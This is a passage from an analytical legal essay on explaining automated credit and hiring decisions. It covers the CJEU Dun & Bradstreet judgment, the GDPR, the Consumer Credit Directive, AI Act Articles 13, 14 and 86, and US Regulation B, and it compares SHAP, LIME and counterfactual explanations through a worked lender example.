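The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled most of the 2017 dispute. The case concerned the Austrian phone customer, whom the court calls CK. Her contract would have cost €10 a month, but an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to add to what it had already told her. The information it had given her included a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found the explanation insufficient. The agency still sent nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided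 that the agency had done enough.

CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

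The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information that the agency sent CK showed a very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

The CJEU began by comparing translations of "meaningful information". The Dutch version uses a word that means useful, the Romanian version one that means relevant, and the Polish version one that means important, while the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information a controller provides has to satisfy all of them.

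The Court then relied on the purpose of the right, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach that result. Selbst and Powles had argued for much the same reading.

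A controller cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller must explain the system even if it is complex. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the controller used. The press release from the Court of Justice of the EU adds "and how they have been used", which is missing from the matching paragraph of the English version of the judgment. The addition changes little, because explaining a procedure requires describing how it uses the data.

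The CJEU suggested that, for a profile like CK's, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The judgment gives CK less help in checking whether the explanation is true. She can check her personal data, because Article 15 separately gives her access to it. The agency must also explain why the score it sent her differed from the actual assessment. But the court did not require the agency to provide the list of other scores that the expert had proposed.

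If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person receives. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. An authority could see the formula while the person gets only a summary, and could check the summary against the formula. This check may never happen if the controller sends a wrong explanation without claiming secrecy.

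### Three explanations for applicant A

Suppose A's lender decides automatically and A asks for an explanation. Under the judgment, the explanation has to meet six conditions:

1. It explains A's own result.
2. It identifies which of A's personal data the lender used.
3. It describes the procedure and principles by which the lender used them.
4. The lender actually applied that procedure and those principles.
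5. It is concise, intelligible and easily accessible.
6. It enables A to express a point of view and contest the decision.

The table applies these conditions to a chart of A's SHAP values, a LIME output fitted to all eight combinations of features, and the closest counterfactual, which is that the lender would have approved A if A's debt had been lower.

| Condition | SHAP chart | LIME output | Closest counterfactual |
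|---|---|---|---|
| A's own result | Yes, compared with a baseline | Yes | Yes |
| Data used | Yes, with the interventional function | Yes, unless a limit on features hides some | No, it mentions only debt |
| Procedure and principles | Partly, without the rule or threshold | Partly, without the rule or threshold | Partly, one change that reverses the refusal |
| Actually applied | Doubtful | No | Yes, as far as it goes |
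| Concise and intelligible | Only if the lender explains the numbers | Only if the lender explains the numbers | Yes |
| Enables A to respond | A little | A little | Somewhat |

The methods differ most in whether the lender applied what they describe. LIME describes a surrogate that the lender never used to make decisions. The surrogate weights debt three times as heavily as income, while the lender's scorecard gives debt only twice as many points. A letter that repeated LIME's ratio would misstate the lender's procedure, even though the surrogate reproduces A's output exactly.

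SHAP is harder to judge because it depends only on which inputs lead to which outputs. A lender using the if-then rule and one using the scorecard refuse exactly the same people, so A's SHAP values for the decision are the same in both cases. A chart of A's points would show the scorecard's correct ratio of two to one, but a method that uses only the final decision cannot reveal that the lender uses points.

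Whether this matters legally depends on what "logic" means. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority takes the word to refer mainly to the relationship between the data and the decision. SHAP describes that relationship, but the authority also expects an individual explanation to give intermediate steps such as scores, which would include A's four points.

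The counterfactual has the best support in the judgment, but lawyers can read the court's suggestion in two ways. The court may have meant that explaining how a change in the data would have affected the decision is enough by itself, or only that such an explanation is clear enough in form. The narrower reading fits better with the rest of the judgment, because the broader one would let the lender send A a letter that mentions neither income nor credit history, even though the lender used both.

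The suggestion also covers more than the closest counterfactual. To say how far different data would have changed the result, the lender has to include changes that would not have helped, such as a higher income alone. If it reports the effect of changing each of A's three features separately, and of changing income and history together, A knows the decision for five of the eight possible combinations of features. If A also knows that a mark against an applicant never helps them, only the lender's actual rule fits these decisions, whereas five rules would fit the closest counterfactual alone.

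This lender doesn't need a post-hoc method. It could write: "We used your debt, income and credit history. High debt counts for two points, and low income and a short history for one each. We refuse applicants with three points or more. You had four. With lower debt you would have had two, and we would have approved the loan." These 50 words meet the first five conditions and give A something to respond to, for example by saying that the debt figure is wrong.

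A lender whose model has a thousand decision trees cannot write this letter. It can list the data it used, give A's score and the threshold, and report several changes to A's data that it has tested on the model, including some that would not have helped. It could add an attribution if it also named the comparison group. Such a letter would be far more informative than any one of the three outputs, but it still might not describe the procedure and principles well enough. National courts will have to decide whether it does.

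### Legal experts on SHAP and counterfactuals

State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge explanations of an imaginary bank's loan decisions. The researchers trained a random forest, a type of tree ensemble, on credit data from southern Germany, and the bank granted a loan if the model's risk score for the applicant was below 0.5. The experts saw explanations from SHAP, DiCE and LORE. DiCE produces several different counterfactuals for the same person. LORE produces an if-then rule for the decision and another that would have led to the opposite decision.

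Nine experts completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's in-house legal adviser. The researchers also interviewed six legal professionals about wider questions, such as conflicts of interest between the bank and its customer. They built their categories from the answers instead of testing a fixed hypothesis.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They had mixed views on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied. Explanations seemed more compliant to the experts when they better enabled people to exercise their rights, and the CJEU reasoned the same way.

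The study had too few participants to show how common these opinions are among lawyers. The researchers assumed that the bank provided the explanations voluntarily and that the explanations were true of the model. The experts found the explanations lacking even under these favourable assumptions. A real bank would also have to show that its explanations were faithful to the model.

### What courts and authorities have demanded

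In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) examined cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU. The disputes concerned which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain and how to balance it against other interests. Metikoš and Ausloos expect the same questions to arise under the AI Act's own right to an explanation.

In some of the best-known cases, drivers requested information from Uber and Ola under Article 15(1)(h). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of these requests in April 2023, though it rejected one driver's. The cases left the article's scope open to argument. It requires information about Article 22 decisions and, "at least in those cases", about their logic, and the quoted phrase could mean that the article also covers some other automated decisions.

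Rijo reports that after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply compliant information. The Dutch authority's 31-page draft guidance from April 2026 goes into more detail. The authority planned to publish the final version later that year, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

Under the draft, an organisation must always provide a general explanation and must provide a specific one on request. The specific explanation covers the data used as factors in the decision, their weights, any intermediate steps and how the data relate to the outcome. The organisation normally has one month to reply, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). Under the draft, organisations should also avoid words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam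 court had found too unclear.

One example in the draft is a letter telling an applicant they "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". The authority prefers a letter stating that the requested loan amount had the most significant impact on the refusal. The second letter is much easier to understand, but it is no more reliable if the top feature changes from one run of SHAP to the next, as it sometimes did in tests by Hwang and colleagues.

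The authority accepts SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as ways to make some complex models more transparent. But according to PPC Land, the draft cites a study that found no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person affected, so organisations may have to add information. For the most opaque models, the authority considers no technique sufficient yet. An organisation must therefore find out whether it can explain such a model's decisions before using it. A language model's own explanation of its decision doesn't count.

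This is only a draft, and one national authority cannot bind the courts. But if courts accepted its position on opaque models, the GDPR would in effect prohibit some models for automated decisions about people, which is close to what Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

The draft also describes a Finnish case that shows what a counterfactual can reveal. A man asked why a lender had automatically refused him a loan, and learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. Software that looks only for changes a person can make, such as paying off debt, would have missed both facts.

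### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that this would be the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and came to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

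According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the systems permanently deactivated the account. CNIL, the French data protection authority, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these decisions were automated because no human took part, and that they significantly affected drivers because a blocked driver could not earn money on the platform.

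The Dutch authority found that Uber had violated Article 22's restriction on automated decisions and had not given drivers enough of the information about them that Article 13 requires. Rijo (2026) notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the authority did not publish how much of the fine was for each violation. The authority says Uber has stopped the practices. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human review. It has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary in October 2026.

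The case is therefore more relevant to when a company may let software decide than to how good an explanation has to be. Even if Uber had attached a SHAP chart to every suspension, the process would still have lacked human involvement.

### Changes to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed to loosen Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, would rewrite the article as a list of situations in which controllers may rely solely on automated processing. A controller could also claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. According to PPC Land, the Dutch government warned that some of the amendments threaten core principles of data protection. Rijo still described the existing text as the law in October 2026.

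The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of Article 22. Rijo reports that since February 2026 it has allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve specially protected data, such as health data.

### Consumer credit

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, whose rules have applied through national laws since 20 November 2026, places a further duty on lenders. Under Article 18(8), a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask the lender for human intervention. That intervention includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

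The directive covers more decisions than the GDPR because the assessment only has to involve automated processing. Suppose a loan officer studies A's whole file, considers the model's score and refuses the loan after real deliberation. The officer's decision falls outside Article 22 because it is not based solely on automated processing, but A can still ask for an explanation under the directive.

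The Dutch authority paid little attention to this difference when it reviewed the Netherlands' draft rules. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Wetgevingstoets concept voor implementatie herziene richtlijn consumentenkrediet* (2026) argues that the provision on automated assessments largely repeats Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR. It reasons that, since the SCHUFA judgment, the GDPR already covers credit assessments based solely on automated processing, and that two similar but differently worded sets of duties could confuse lenders. It recommends deleting the provision or clarifying how it relates to the GDPR. Clarifying it would be better, because deletion would remove the explanation for people like A whose loan officer actually made the decision.

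The directive also requires the lender to explain the score, even if it came from a credit agency. The SCHUFA judgment lets consumers ask the agency for an explanation because lenders generally don't know how it calculates its scores. A lender that buys scores will now have to get enough information from the agency to explain them.

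## What the EU AI Act requires of explanations

When a lender buys scoring software or scores, the people who know how the system works are at another company. The AI Act therefore requires the provider to help the deployer understand the system, and the deployer to explain its decisions to the people they affect. A lender that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it has both duties.

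The duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and the law firm COBALT gives recruitment, education and creditworthiness assessment as examples. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

| | Article 13 | Article 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Provider | Provider | Deployer |
| To whom | Deployer | The deployer's staff who oversee the system | Affected person |
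| When | When supplying the system | By design, for the whole time the system is in use | After a decision, if the person asks |
| About what | The system and how to read its outputs | The system and particular outputs | The decision and the system's part in it |
| Start date for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026, but probably with no effect yet |

### Instructions for the deployer

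Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Among other things, the provider must use them to describe the system's technical ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output, and to give deployers information that helps them interpret that output.

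Both items begin with "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no explanation feature could argue that it has nothing to describe. The provider would still have to make the output interpretable, but for a credit score that might only mean stating the scale, the threshold and how often applicants with each score default.

If the provider includes SHAP values, the instructions should name the baseline and the value function. A's debt can appear to be the main reason for the refusal or to have no effect, depending on the baseline, so a loan officer who does not know the baseline cannot interpret the value correctly.

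Article 13 requires enough transparency for providers and deployers to meet their obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III, but the duty to explain decisions to affected people is in Chapter IX. Article 13 does not expressly oblige the provider to supply what the deployer will need for those explanations, so a careful lender would write that obligation into the purchase contract.

### Human oversight

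The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

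Overseers should interpret the output taking into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This is the closest any of the three articles comes to mentioning post-hoc methods, and it does not require such tools to exist.

Attributions are also of limited help in catching mistakes. A SHAP chart would not show that A's file contained another person's debts. The officer would find that error by comparing the file with A's bank statements. A chart that makes every output look reasoned could strengthen automation bias.

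For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. The check does not require an explanation of how the system found the match.

### The affected person's right

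Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision that affects them based on the output of an Annex III system. In the European Commission's text, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under this wording, the person's own view of the harm counts, so a deployer could not refuse an explanation merely because it thinks the decision was harmless.

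The right to an explanation does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, although Annex III lists them. It also does not cover systems that fall under an Annex III heading but do not materially influence decisions, because Article 6 exempts them from the high-risk category. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the Commission, in its draft guidelines, treats this exemption as narrow and expects companies to document their reasons for using it.

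The deployer must give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in reaching the decision and of the main basis for the decision. A method such as SHAP cannot determine either from the model alone.

Suppose an employer's system ranks 200 job applicants. A recruiter reads the top 20 files, with the ranks visible, and invites five people to interview, but not the applicant ranked 15th. A SHAP chart could show that a gap in employment lowered this applicant's rank, but not whether the recruiter took the rank into account or rejected the application over a missing certificate that the system never used.

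The employer can explain this only if the recruiter recorded her reasons. An applicant ranked fourth who did badly at interview would need a different explanation, because the system's ranking helped them and the main elements of the decision came from the interview.

If a loan officer makes the final decision, A's lender could write: "Our system gave you four points and recommends refusal at three or more. A loan officer checked your payslips and followed the recommendation. The main reasons were your high debt, low income and short credit history." A post-hoc method might help with the last sentence, but the rest depends on the lender's records of what its staff did.

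### How Article 86 differs from the GDPR right

Dirutigliano and Baldini contrast the AI Act's explicit right to an explanation with the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU has since interpreted the GDPR wording as a right to an explanation too, so the two laws now differ in practice mainly in which decisions they cover.

The largest difference between the GDPR right and Article 86 is human involvement. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, including a score that a lender draws on strongly. Article 86 also applies when a person makes the decision, as long as it is based on the system's output. The job applicant ranked 15th would therefore rely on Article 86. The applicant ranked 150th has a strong claim under the GDPR, because nobody read the file and the ranking effectively decided the outcome.

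In other respects Article 86 is narrower than the GDPR. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, whereas the GDPR applies to significant automated decisions in any field where a company uses personal data. It also gives no right to human intervention or to contest the decision, both of which the GDPR grants when a controller relies on a contract or consent.

EU or national law can make exceptions to Article 86 if those exceptions comply with EU law. The article's right to an explanation applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. An applicant with a full right to an explanation under the GDPR therefore cannot claim a second one under Article 86.

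Article 86 therefore adds little in consumer lending. If software refuses A, the GDPR applies. If a loan officer refuses A with the software's help, the Consumer Credit Directive already requires an explanation of the creditworthiness assessment. Article 86 could still add something if the lender refused A for a reason other than creditworthiness, such as having stopped financing second-hand cars. It is likely to matter more in recruitment and education, where people often decide with a system's help and no equivalent of the credit directive applies.

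### Whether the right already applies

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain Articles 13 and 14. These sections were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The legislators explained in the recitals that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and is separate from the pending proposal to amend the GDPR.

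The amendment does not postpone Article 86. The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, and Chapter IX sets no later date for this right. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same date for Article 86. Formally, people have had the right for four months.

Law firms' summaries of the amendment do not settle whether anyone can use Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies not to assume a general postponement and advises them to check the date of each obligation, but does not discuss the article. Reed Smith's overview of what began on 2 August and COBALT's timeline also omit it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* refers only to a postponement of "the rules on high-risk AI systems", which a reader could easily take to include Article 86.

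The Act itself gives reason to doubt that the Article 86 right to an explanation has any effect yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. This argument is not conclusive, because Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, whose list includes creditworthiness assessment.

The other, stronger reason is that Article 111(2) exempts operators of systems that reached the market before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, unless a system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. The Act's definition of "operator" includes deployers. Since that date has not arrived, Article 111(2), read literally, exempts deployers of every scoring or recruitment system in use today, so they do not yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

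A court might read the exemption more narrowly. The recital on Article 111(2) refers to giving providers time and sparing existing products new certification, and telling a job applicant how a recruiter used a ranking requires neither a redesign nor a certificate. But Article 111(2) itself refers to "operators" and to "this Regulation" as a whole, and a recital cannot easily override those words. The better reading is that Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026 but will have little or no practical effect before December 2027.

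The exemption can also last well beyond that date. According to the recital, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. A bank could buy a scoring system in 2029 that its maker first sold in 2027 and still be exempt, as long as the design had not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

COBALT points out that the amendment does not define a significant change. Lenders need to know whether retraining a model on new data changes its design. If it does, a lender that retrains every quarter would lose the exemption within months. Otherwise, the lender could keep the exemption even after replacing the model's entire content several times.

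Before the amendment, a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told people to expect the Article 86 right from 2 August. Someone who follows that advice now and cites only Article 86 may well be refused. They would do better to cite the GDPR or the credit directive, which apply however old the lender's system is.

### Standards and guidelines

None of the three articles mentions SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals or any other method. They do not require a post-hoc explanation, and a lender with a simple scorecard could comply without one. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* treats explainability techniques as engineering practices that can help providers comply with Article 13. It maps them to the general transparency requirement and to the items in the instructions about explaining and interpreting output.

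Phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" are vague, but harmonised standards could make them more precise. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard might, for example, require a provider to report how often the top three reasons change when it reruns SHAP. COBALT reported after the amendment came into force that the standards were still in development. The legislators asked the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time" but set no date for most of them.

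The European Commission has adopted guidelines on transparency under Article 50, which covers matters such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and labelling generated images. The guidelines do not cover how to explain a refused loan. Separate guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in August, when Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advised companies to start evaluating them.

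Future guidance may not help much with Article 86. The amended Act calls for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but not on Article 86. The standards are likewise meant for Chapter III's requirements for high-risk systems. A lender could follow all the guidelines and standards and still have to work out for itself what makes an explanation "clear and meaningful". The CJEU's judgment on the Austrian phone customer is probably the best available guide, although it interprets a different law.

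### Scoring the methods against the Act

With no standards available, Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which methods suit which articles. They searched 30 surveys covering more than 100 explanation algorithms and kept ten algorithms that at least ten surveys cited. The team's lawyer read each provision and decided which properties it requires of an explanation. The team then rated every method on each property, from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully present).

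The properties fall into three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. For method $a$ and article $r$, the compliance score is

$$S(a,r)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}_r|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{R}_r}\frac{\sum_{s}\lambda_s\,\mathrm{Score}(a,s)}{\sum_{s}\lambda_s}$$

The formula takes a weighted average within each category, then an unweighted average across categories. $\mathcal{R}_r$ is the set of categories that the article requires, $s$ is a required property in category $p$, $\lambda_s$ is that property's legal weight, and $\mathrm{Score}(a,s)$ is the method's rating on a scale up to 1. Dividing the ratings by five reproduces the published scores.

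A method scores zero on an article if it produces a different kind of explanation from the one the article requires. Partial dependence plots score zero on Article 86, which concerns individual decisions, because they show how a model's average output changes as one feature varies.

Sovrano and colleagues require five properties for Article 86. They do not require completeness, which fits the article's requirement to explain only the "main elements" of a decision. The table gives their ratings for four of the methods.

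| Property | Weight | SHAP | Anchors | DiCE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only features that influence the output | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Leaves out only irrelevant features | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stays stable for similar cases | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resists manipulation | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Uses few features | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Score for Article 86 | | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

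SHAP scores 1 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, an average of 0.80. Anchors score 0.7, 0.33 and 1, an average of 0.68. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to improve a set of if-then rules, comes third in the published ranking with 0.67. The formula gives the counterfactual method DiCE the same score.

Sovrano and colleagues score explanation methods against Articles 13 and 14 together, counting a reasonable degree of completeness but not brevity. SHAP scores highest at 0.84, followed by RuleSHAP at 0.70 and partial dependence plots at 0.65. The researchers suggest that companies keep SHAP results in the technical file and show users simpler rules or decision trees. They also suggest adding counterfactuals or rules to simplify the result for affected people.

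### How much the scores can bear

The ratings are expert judgements revised from ChatGPT's drafts, and the researchers warn that the scores do not prove legal compliance. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe a score as a percentage of regulatory alignment. That description is misleading. A court would not measure a letter's compliance with Article 86 as a percentage, so an 80% for SHAP has no legal meaning.

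The formula also lets a strength in one category make up for a failure in another. Anchors come second because their brevity offsets the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers consider mandatory. Under an actual legal duty, brevity would be a weak defense for a lender whose reasons changed every time it ran the software. Because a rating of 1 becomes 0.2 on the new scale, a method also earns some credit even for a property it lacks.

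Sovrano and colleagues shifted the legal weights up or down by as much as 0.2, and the ranking did not change. This supports the ranking less than it appears to. SHAP's two faithfulness ratings are equal, as are its two robustness ratings, so its score for Article 86 is 0.80 whatever the legal weights. Sovrano and colleagues also kept the ratings and the equal importance of the three categories fixed. If complexity counts double, which is reasonable for a letter to a member of the public, anchors score higher than SHAP (0.76 against 0.75).

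SHAP's two perfect marks for faithfulness are the most questionable ratings. They assume that SHAP credits only the features that contribute to an output, and that it reports all of them. Conditional SHAP fails the first condition because it gives credit to district, which the lender's model ignores. Interventional SHAP doesn't credit unused features, so a high mark for this property is defensible for that version. The 5 for reporting all contributing features is much harder to justify, because a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of exactly zero.

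If both marks fall to 3, SHAP's score drops to 0.67, just below anchors. Its stability mark of 4 is also generous for versions that draw a random baseline, because the top reasons often changed in tests by Hwang and colleagues. With marks of 4 for both faithfulness properties and 2 for stability, SHAP scores 0.64. This doesn't make anchors the better choice, since their ratings are just as open to dispute and a single anchor often covers few cases. But a lender should not choose SHAP because of its higher score, since reasonable experts could disagree about the marks enough to erase its lead.

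LIME's low ranking is more reliable, because it has no rating above 3 and SHAP scores at least as high on every property. The scores are useful for this kind of screening, and Sovrano and colleagues plan to have legal and technical experts test them on real high-risk systems.

Those experts will also need to look beyond the model, because the rated properties describe only how well a method explains a model's output, not what the deployer did with it. Even a method with a perfect score could explain only why the system ranked the job applicant 15th, and the applicant would have to ask the employer why they got no interview.

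## Reasons for refusal under United States law

In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation B requires lenders to give refused loan applicants a short list of reasons. The rule implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending. Lenders must give reasons whether they based the decision on a loan officer's judgment, a scorecard or a model made up of a thousand decision trees.

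The lender has 30 days to respond once an application is complete. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or tells the applicant of the right to receive them. *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion on the website BankersOnline, quotes the rule as requiring reasons that are "specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The example lender therefore could not give "You had four points, and we refuse anyone with three or more" as its only reason, even though it decided that way.

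In its official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no required number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must come from the factors it scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. This applies even when a factor's connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of a car.

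### Two ways of choosing the reasons

An applicant may score badly on twenty of a scorecard's thirty factors, so the lender needs a way to decide which were the principal reasons for refusal. The commentary describes two methods, both of which compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. The first uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

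This is the same choice as SHAP's choice of baseline. If a scorecard gives $s_j(x_j)$ points for factor $j$, the SHAP value of that factor for the total score is

$$\phi_j=s_j(x_j)-\mathrm{E}_B\bigl[s_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

where $B$ is the baseline. With all applicants as the baseline, this is the commentary's second method. With those who only just passed, it is the first. (The example lender's points count against people, so a shortfall shows up as a positive number.)

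When all eight combinations of features are equally common, the two methods agree about applicant A: debt accounts for 1 point, and income and history for 0.5 each. If the mix of applicants is different, the methods can disagree badly. Suppose that of every 100 applicants, 42 have high debt, 23 have a low income and 23 have a short history. Thirty have two points and only just pass. Of these, 27 have high debt, a good income and a long history, and three have low debt, a low income and a short history.

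| | Debt | Income | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's points | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of all applicants | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| A's difference from all applicants | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A's difference from those who only just passed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Debt is A's main problem when A is compared with all applicants, but it ranks last when A is compared with those who only just passed, since most of them owe as much as A does and passed on the strength of their income and credit history. A lender that used the second comparison and listed two reasons would cite income and credit history in its letter to A and omit debt. Improving income or credit history alone would not have changed the decision, but reducing debt alone would have. The lender would still have followed a method that the CFPB describes as acceptable.

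The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the first two. For a scorecard, SHAP easily qualifies if the lender uses either group as the baseline. A baseline of zeros or a few condensed cases would be harder to defend. The problem with LIME is that it measures what each mark adds without comparing A with anyone. Applied to A's points, it returns weights of 2, 1 and 1 whatever the mix of applicants.

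In a tree ensemble, factors do not have separate scores, so a lender cannot do the calculation described in the commentary. SHAP is a natural extension of that calculation because it gives the same answer when the model simply adds up a score for each factor. But the commentary does not discuss models like tree ensembles, and a lender that uses SHAP to explain one must still show that the reasons it gives accurately describe the factors the model used.

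### From attributions to a notice

Turning attributions into a notice takes four steps, and each can introduce an error.

First, the lender computes the attributions, for which it must choose an output to explain and a baseline for comparison. The commentary's methods compare scores, which is a reason to explain A's points rather than the refusal.

Second, the lender groups features that carry overlapping information. The example lender has no such features, but a real one might measure credit history by the age of the oldest account, the average age of all accounts and the time since the first loan. If these three equally shared the 0.5 points that A's short history accounts for, each would get about 0.17. In a model with thirty features, all three could then miss the top four, even though their combined points would have made the list. Adding their points together before ranking prevents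 this. But a group can be too broad. "Information in your credit report" might rank first in every letter without telling applicants what in their report led to the refusal.

Third, the lender ranks the groups that counted against the applicant and keeps the top few. A's income and history tie for second place. Software that prints only two reasons would have to drop one by an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order.

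Fourth, the lender translates each remaining group into a reason code, a number that stands for a standard phrase. This step can turn a correct attribution into a false reason. The sample notices for Regulation B, which CustomsMobile reproduces, offer several standard phrases. One of them, "Excessive obligations in relation to income", would be wrong even for an applicant with high debt and a low income, because the example lender gives two points for high debt whatever the applicant earns. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would also be wrong, because the lender ignores the amount requested. Accurate phrases would be "level of debt", "income" and "length of credit history". They can be this short because the commentary accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence".

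### Whether A's notice may list income and history

Neither a higher income nor a longer history alone would have been enough for approval, so it may seem untrue to call either income or length of history a reason for the refusal.

The objection assumes that something is a reason only if changing it would have changed the result. This test fails when no single change would have prevented the refusal. Suppose a stricter lender used the same points but refused anyone with two or more. Lower debt would leave A with two points, and either of the other changes would leave A with three, so by this test the lender would have refused A for no reason.

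Regulation B instead requires the lender to give the principal reasons from among the factors it scored. The lender scored income and history, both counted against A, and together they made up half of A's points. A notice that lists debt, income and history is true, and it stays below the maximum of four reasons that the CFPB considers useful. It is also safer than a notice that lists only debt, since a lender may not leave out a principal reason.

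But applicant A could still read an accurate notice as advice to find a better-paid job. The lender could prevent this by adding two sentences: "Lower debt alone would have led to approval. A higher income or a longer credit history alone would not." Regulation B does not require these sentences. To write them, the lender has to rerun the application with each change, because SHAP does not provide this information.

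### Reasons from outside the model

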